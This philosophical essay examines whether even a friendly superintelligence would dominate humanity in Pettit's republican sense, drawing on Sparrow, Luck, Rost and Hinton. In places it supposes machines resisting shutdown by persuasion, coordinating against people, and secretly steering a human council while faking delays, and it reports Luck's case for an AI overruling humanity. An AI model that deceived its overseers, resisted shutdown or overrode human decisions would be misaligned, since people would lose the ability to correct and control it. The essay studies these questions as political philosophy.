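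Interfering with someone's choices doesn't always mean dominating them. Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, describes a drinker who gives a friend the key to the drinks cabinet and makes the friend promise not to return it until 24 hours after being asked. The friend restricts the drinker's choices, but on the drinker's own terms. Laws can work similarly if citizens control the government that makes them.

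Power over people can shape how they behave even if it is never used. In 1792 Mary Wollstonecraft described wives who had to flatter their husbands because the law put them in their husbands' power, an example that IEET's *Freedom* takes from Pettit's work. A wife might flatter her husband so well that he never refused her anything, and still spend her life managing his moods.

Pettit also separates the worry that someone will interfere from the worry that someone has the power to. If a kind machine had one chance in 10,000 of turning against people each year, the risk would be about 1 per cent over a century and 63 per cent over 10,000 years. Better engineering could reduce the risk almost to nothing, but the machine would still have the power to interfere. People who care only about what actually happens to them will find it hard to worry about that power, which explains much of the disagreement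 about kind machines.

### Sparrow's argument about pets

In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said of future computers, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that this would not be lucky. A superintelligence could interfere in any human choice, and people could not stop it. Even a friendly one would have this power, so people would live under its domination. Anyone who values freedom therefore has a strong reason not to build one.

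Pets are a more revealing comparison here than zoo animals. A zookeeper decides where an animal lives, what it eats and whether it breeds, so people in a human zoo would be unfree by either definition. A dog allowed anywhere in the house may get nearly everything it wants, but Sparrow argues that it still runs and plays only because its owner allows it. Animals in a nature preserve may never meet a warden, but they too depend on people elsewhere deciding not to build on the land.

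A friendly AI might ask people what they wanted and then do it. Sparrow replies that a government is compatible with freedom only if it listens to its citizens and they can stop it when its reasons don't convince them, if necessary by overthrowing it. Most writers on the subject assume that people could not overthrow a superintelligent machine. People would then have reason to please the machine, as cats and dogs please whoever feeds them.

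Sparrow concludes that anyone who takes superintelligence seriously should reconsider doing AI research at all, and calls the effort to make AI friendly a distraction. The case against doing the research holds if freedom matters enough and a halt is possible. But calling friendly AI a distraction goes too far, because if somebody builds a superintelligence anyway, a friendly master is far better than a hostile one. Sparrow also grants that people might sometimes do well to accept the position of a pet.

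### Luck's comparison with God

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, agrees that a friendly superintelligence would dominate people but doubts that this would have to be bad. Luck applies Sparrow's argument to God. An all-powerful God could interfere in any choice, and nobody could remove God from power or face God as an equal. If Sparrow is right, people who value freedom should hope that God does not exist. Luck expects many people to reject that conclusion, including some who don't believe in God but would like to. They would have to give up one of Sparrow's premises.

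Some people would keep the premises and accept the conclusion. The philosopher Thomas Nagel wrote in 1997 that he hoped there was no God. A believer could also reply that a perfectly good God is unable to wrong anyone, whereas a friendly AI chooses not to. This reply is incomplete, because Pettit's definition also covers well-meant interference that people cannot control. A bigger difference is that nobody decided to create God, but some people would decide to build a superintelligence and everyone else would have to live under it. A person can be glad that such a wise ruler exists and still object that others created it without asking them.

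The comparison shows that many people don't treat freedom from domination as an absolute requirement. It gives little reason to think an AI would be a suitable exception, and Luck is not confident that it would be.

Luck's better argument, which doesn't depend on God, compares two imagined futures. In both, people grow rich and decadent with the help of a friendly AI and decide to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten their comfort. In one, the AI cannot act against human interests, and people destroy or enslave all other sentient life. In the other, the AI stops them. Luck thinks the second future is plainly better and concludes that people should want "optimal" freedom, meaning as much freedom as they can have while something can still stop them when it is right to do so.

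Luck's argument is persuasive about atrocities. But a free society also stops its members from committing atrocities, using police whom the public controls. Luck's example differs because all of humanity is the wrongdoer, so only an outsider can intervene. Even then, the outsider would need only the power to prevent mass killing, not the power to decide whom people marry or what they read. But a machine strong enough to stop a civilisation that travels between stars could probably control those choices too. Luck's case is therefore much stronger if the machine's power can have limits that the machine cannot remove.

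### Constraints the machine cannot change

Sparrow considers an AI designed never to want to harm people. If it could still act on such a wish were one to arise, people remain at its mercy. If it cannot form the wish, it may no longer have that power over them. Simpson notes that Pettit accepts an inner check on power when the check is disabling, as a phobia is. For example, someone too frightened of heights to climb onto a roof has no power to push anyone off it.

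Sparrow doubts that a machine with such limits would be a genuine agent. Luck answers that a decent person cannot form a desire to torture a child for fun but is still an agent, which seems right. Deciding what the constraint should be is harder. A rule against entering a certain valley removes a specific power, but a machine forbidden to harm human interests would keep most of its power because it would judge what those interests are. Sparrow adds that making the machine's motives permanent would also make any mistake in them permanent.

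In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) describes three ways a superintelligence might stay open to correction. It might value being correctable, which would make resistance unlikely but still possible. Its design might make resistance impossible however clever it became, but nobody has shown how to do this for such a capable system. Or it might not be clever enough to resist, but then it would not be the superintelligence in question. Vinge thought that rules strict enough to work would make a machine less able than unrestricted ones, so competition would favour the unrestricted machines, which are more dangerous.

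A selfish machine might also limit what it takes from people. According to *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025), it could gain by promising to charge a fixed tax or to follow a fair procedure before taking anything, because people produce more when they expect to keep some of what they produce. Like the protection that trade offers, this restraint lasts only while people produce something the machine wants.

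### A right to leave

Pettit would deny a state the power to keep people inside its borders. For people governed by a machine, the right to leave matters most when another place is nearly as good and the machine cannot reach it. The machine can then make life only slightly worse before people leave. Leaving changes little if the same machine rules everywhere, as Yudkowsky's Sysop would across the whole Solar System.

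People who leave may also give up more each year. Suppose living standards start at the same level, then rise by 5 per cent a year under the machines and by 1 per cent in a human-only zone. After fifty years the machines' side is about seven times as rich, and anyone who moves to the zone loses about six sevenths of their standard of living. The machines would not have to close the border to keep most people in. A right to leave therefore removes some of the machines' power over people with somewhere good to go, but for everyone else it mainly discourages abuse.

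### A human veto

If a machine truly could not act without permission, a veto would remove its power to interfere. But Rost argues that a legal right to say no is not enough unless people can use it in practice. Legislators know far less about money than central bankers do, but they can see whether prices are rising, question the bank's governor and change its mandate. With a superintelligence, they might be unable to judge its work, or even to tell whether it had caused a particular result.

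Geoffrey Hinton expects that a clever enough machine could persuade people not to switch it off. In an interview with Zhao (2025), *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, he imagined it explaining that without it the electricity would fail and people would starve. That might be true. If machines ran the power stations and the farms, shutting them down could kill more people than almost any abuse the shutdown was meant to stop. People would be more willing to use a veto over single decisions, such as a new law, if essential services kept running.

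It also matters who holds the veto. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) warns that if a few people controlled an AI able to dominate humanity, power would be more concentrated than ever before. Everyone else would then be subject to those people instead of to the AI. Pettit's answer to this problem in states is for citizens to share control equally, through elections, courts and protest. If a decision goes against someone, such as one to build a prison near their home, they should have good reason to think it was bad luck and not ill will. People could hardly judge this if no human could follow the reasoning behind the decision.

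### Several powers that check one another

Suppose five machines of equal strength share control, and any three of them can stop the other two. No machine could interfere alone. If each independently had a 2 per cent chance of turning hostile within a century, the chance that three or more would do so is about one in 13,000. A flaw the machines shared could easily be the bigger danger, as it could for an institution that keeps several copies of its founding instructions.

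People would still depend on the group. Simpson describes a slave with three kind masters, any two of whom could interfere by acting together, and argues that the slave is unfree because he relies on their joint goodwill. If so, nobody who lives among other people has ever been free in Pettit's sense, because enough neighbours could always combine against anyone, even a king. People who came to depend on machines would then not lose a freedom they had before.

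Pettit replies that people who might form a hostile group are not yet a group with power. Drivers jointly avoid collisions by following the rules of the road, but they have no shared plan for attacking cyclists. Racist customers in a café do dominate a newcomer if each knows that the others would join in. The reply works well for ordinary neighbours, who would find it hard to agree on an attack. Machines might arrange one in seconds, and copies of the same model might predict, without communicating, that the others would help. Machines of different designs, built by rival owners, would have less reason to expect that help. Even so, dividing power among machines removes their individual power far more reliably than their collective power.

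### The appearance of mastery

In Vinge's most hopeful future, people who chose to stay unaltered would be treated kindly and perhaps given "the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves". He mentioned this only in passing, but a very capable machine could make that appearance convincing. For example, a town council might vote on roads and schools and have machines carry out its decisions. But the machines would also choose which proposals the council considers and what its members read. If the council still approved a project that the machines were steering it away from, the machines could delay the project and make the delays look accidental.

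The council members may be happier than they would be under open machine rule, because they feel useful and have no reason to bow to anyone. But in Pettit's account, deceiving people about their options is a form of interference. Machines that keep up a pretence have to interfere almost every day, whereas the kind master can leave his slave alone for years. The pretence also makes mistakes harder to correct. If the machines' idea of a good life gradually went wrong, the council would see no need to take back control, because it would think it was already in control.

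The problem is the deception, not the ceremonial role. British monarchs have approved every bill since 1708, but they and the public know that they are expected to. The Polish job-centre clerks, unlike Vinge's masters, had real power to overrule their computer but almost never used it. From outside, the two cases could look the same. The council could test its power by ordering something that clearly conflicted with the machines' goals, though a clever machine might obey small orders of this kind and resist only large ones.

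Giving people real control over the machines would create a different problem if the machines had interests of their own, because the machines' freedom would then depend on people's permission, instead of the reverse.

### Dependence that people already accept

Many people would choose comfort over freedom. Luck quotes Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, who said in 2015 that people would "want to be the family pet". Someone with a painful illness could reasonably prefer a cure from a machine nobody controls to freedom without a cure. Sparrow thinks only spectacular benefits could justify giving up freedom, but ending most disease and poverty would be such a benefit.

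People also live with powers they cannot match. Children depend on their parents, and the philosopher Anca Gheaus, whom Luck cites, argues that parents could not give proper care and intimacy unless they had some power to interfere without being held to account. She favours whichever way of raising children dominates them least. The very old often depend on carers, and no citizen alone can resist a large state's army.

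Each of these arrangements has limits that protection by a superintelligence might not have. Children grow up and become their parents' equals. Most old people helped make the rules that protect them, and their carers expect to be old one day. Officials and soldiers are citizens, no cleverer on average than everyone else, and they can refuse orders.

Rule by a superintelligence would differ from ordinary dependence mainly because no human could hold the stronger party to account. Some people with severe intellectual disabilities also need care all their lives and never catch up with their carers. They are safest when relatives, inspectors and judges, who are as able as the carers, can step in on their behalf. Humanity as a whole would have no such allies except other machines.

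The philosopher Niko Kolodny, whom Pettit is answering, thinks that people chiefly object to being another person's inferior, and that inferiority is less serious when it is brief, limited or easy to escape. Only humans can make someone inferior in Kolodny's sense, so it seems a machine ruler could be less insulting than a human one, and some people may well feel that way. Pettit tests Kolodny's view on Nora, the wife in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, whose husband Torvald has legal power over her. By Kolodny's standard, a husband with enough goodwill could solve her problem without any change in the law, but Pettit thinks she needs the law to change.

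On any view of freedom, accepting comfort for oneself differs from accepting it for everyone. Someone who moves into a care home chooses for themselves and can often leave. A generation that permanently handed control to machines would also be choosing for its grandchildren, some of whom might prefer to be poorer and in charge.

### Machines as mothers

At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Hinton proposed giving AI "maternal instincts", according to Egan's report *The 'godfather of AI' reveals the only way humanity can survive*. The only case he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby and its mother. He told Zhao that a great deal of evolution had gone into making this possible. A mother cannot bear the sound of her baby crying, her hormones reward her for kindness, and she cares about the baby. A machine with similar feelings could rewrite its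 own code but would not want to, just as most mothers would refuse to switch off their concern for their children. If one machine mother turned dangerous, the others might restrain it.

Hinton had held this view for only a few months and did not know how engineers could put it into practice. By Pettit's test, the proposal leaves the machine's power in place and aims to make misuse unlikely. Hinton openly acknowledges this, saying that "an assistant is someone you can fire", unlike a mother (TechCentral.ie, 2026). A baby's "control" over its mother is also limited, since it can cry but she decides what the crying means.

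The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li told CNN that Hinton's framing was wrong and that nobody should have to give up their dignity. She wants AI that preserves people's ability to act for themselves. Egan reports that Emmett Shear, who runs an AI alignment company, would rather build cooperative relationships between people and machines than try to instil human values in the machines. Neither objection explains how people could keep control of something much cleverer than they are, the problem that led Hinton to his proposal.

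Futurism's *Mommy Issues* questions whether mothers have a maternal instinct, and quotes an essay that calls it an image men constructed and passed off as science. Parents do love their children, but relatives, neighbours and the law also press them to provide care. Engineers who copied only the love would leave out this pressure, which is part of what keeps babies safe. Hinton's other machine mothers might put some of that pressure on a faulty one, provided they did not share its fault.

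Even a perfectly loving machine would have to decide when to overrule people. *Positive Alignment* (2026) raises the questions of when an AI may resist what someone says they want for the sake of their long-term good, and who is entitled to define that good. A mother takes the scissors from a two-year-old, but by the time her child is thirty she can usually only advise. If every adult is like a toddler compared with the machine, people never reach an age at which it should stop overruling them. Its designers would have to choose where it stops. For instance, they could have it let adults make their own mistakes unless they endangered others, and tell them truthfully who was in charge. People would still need its permission, but they would have much more say over their own lives than a pet has.
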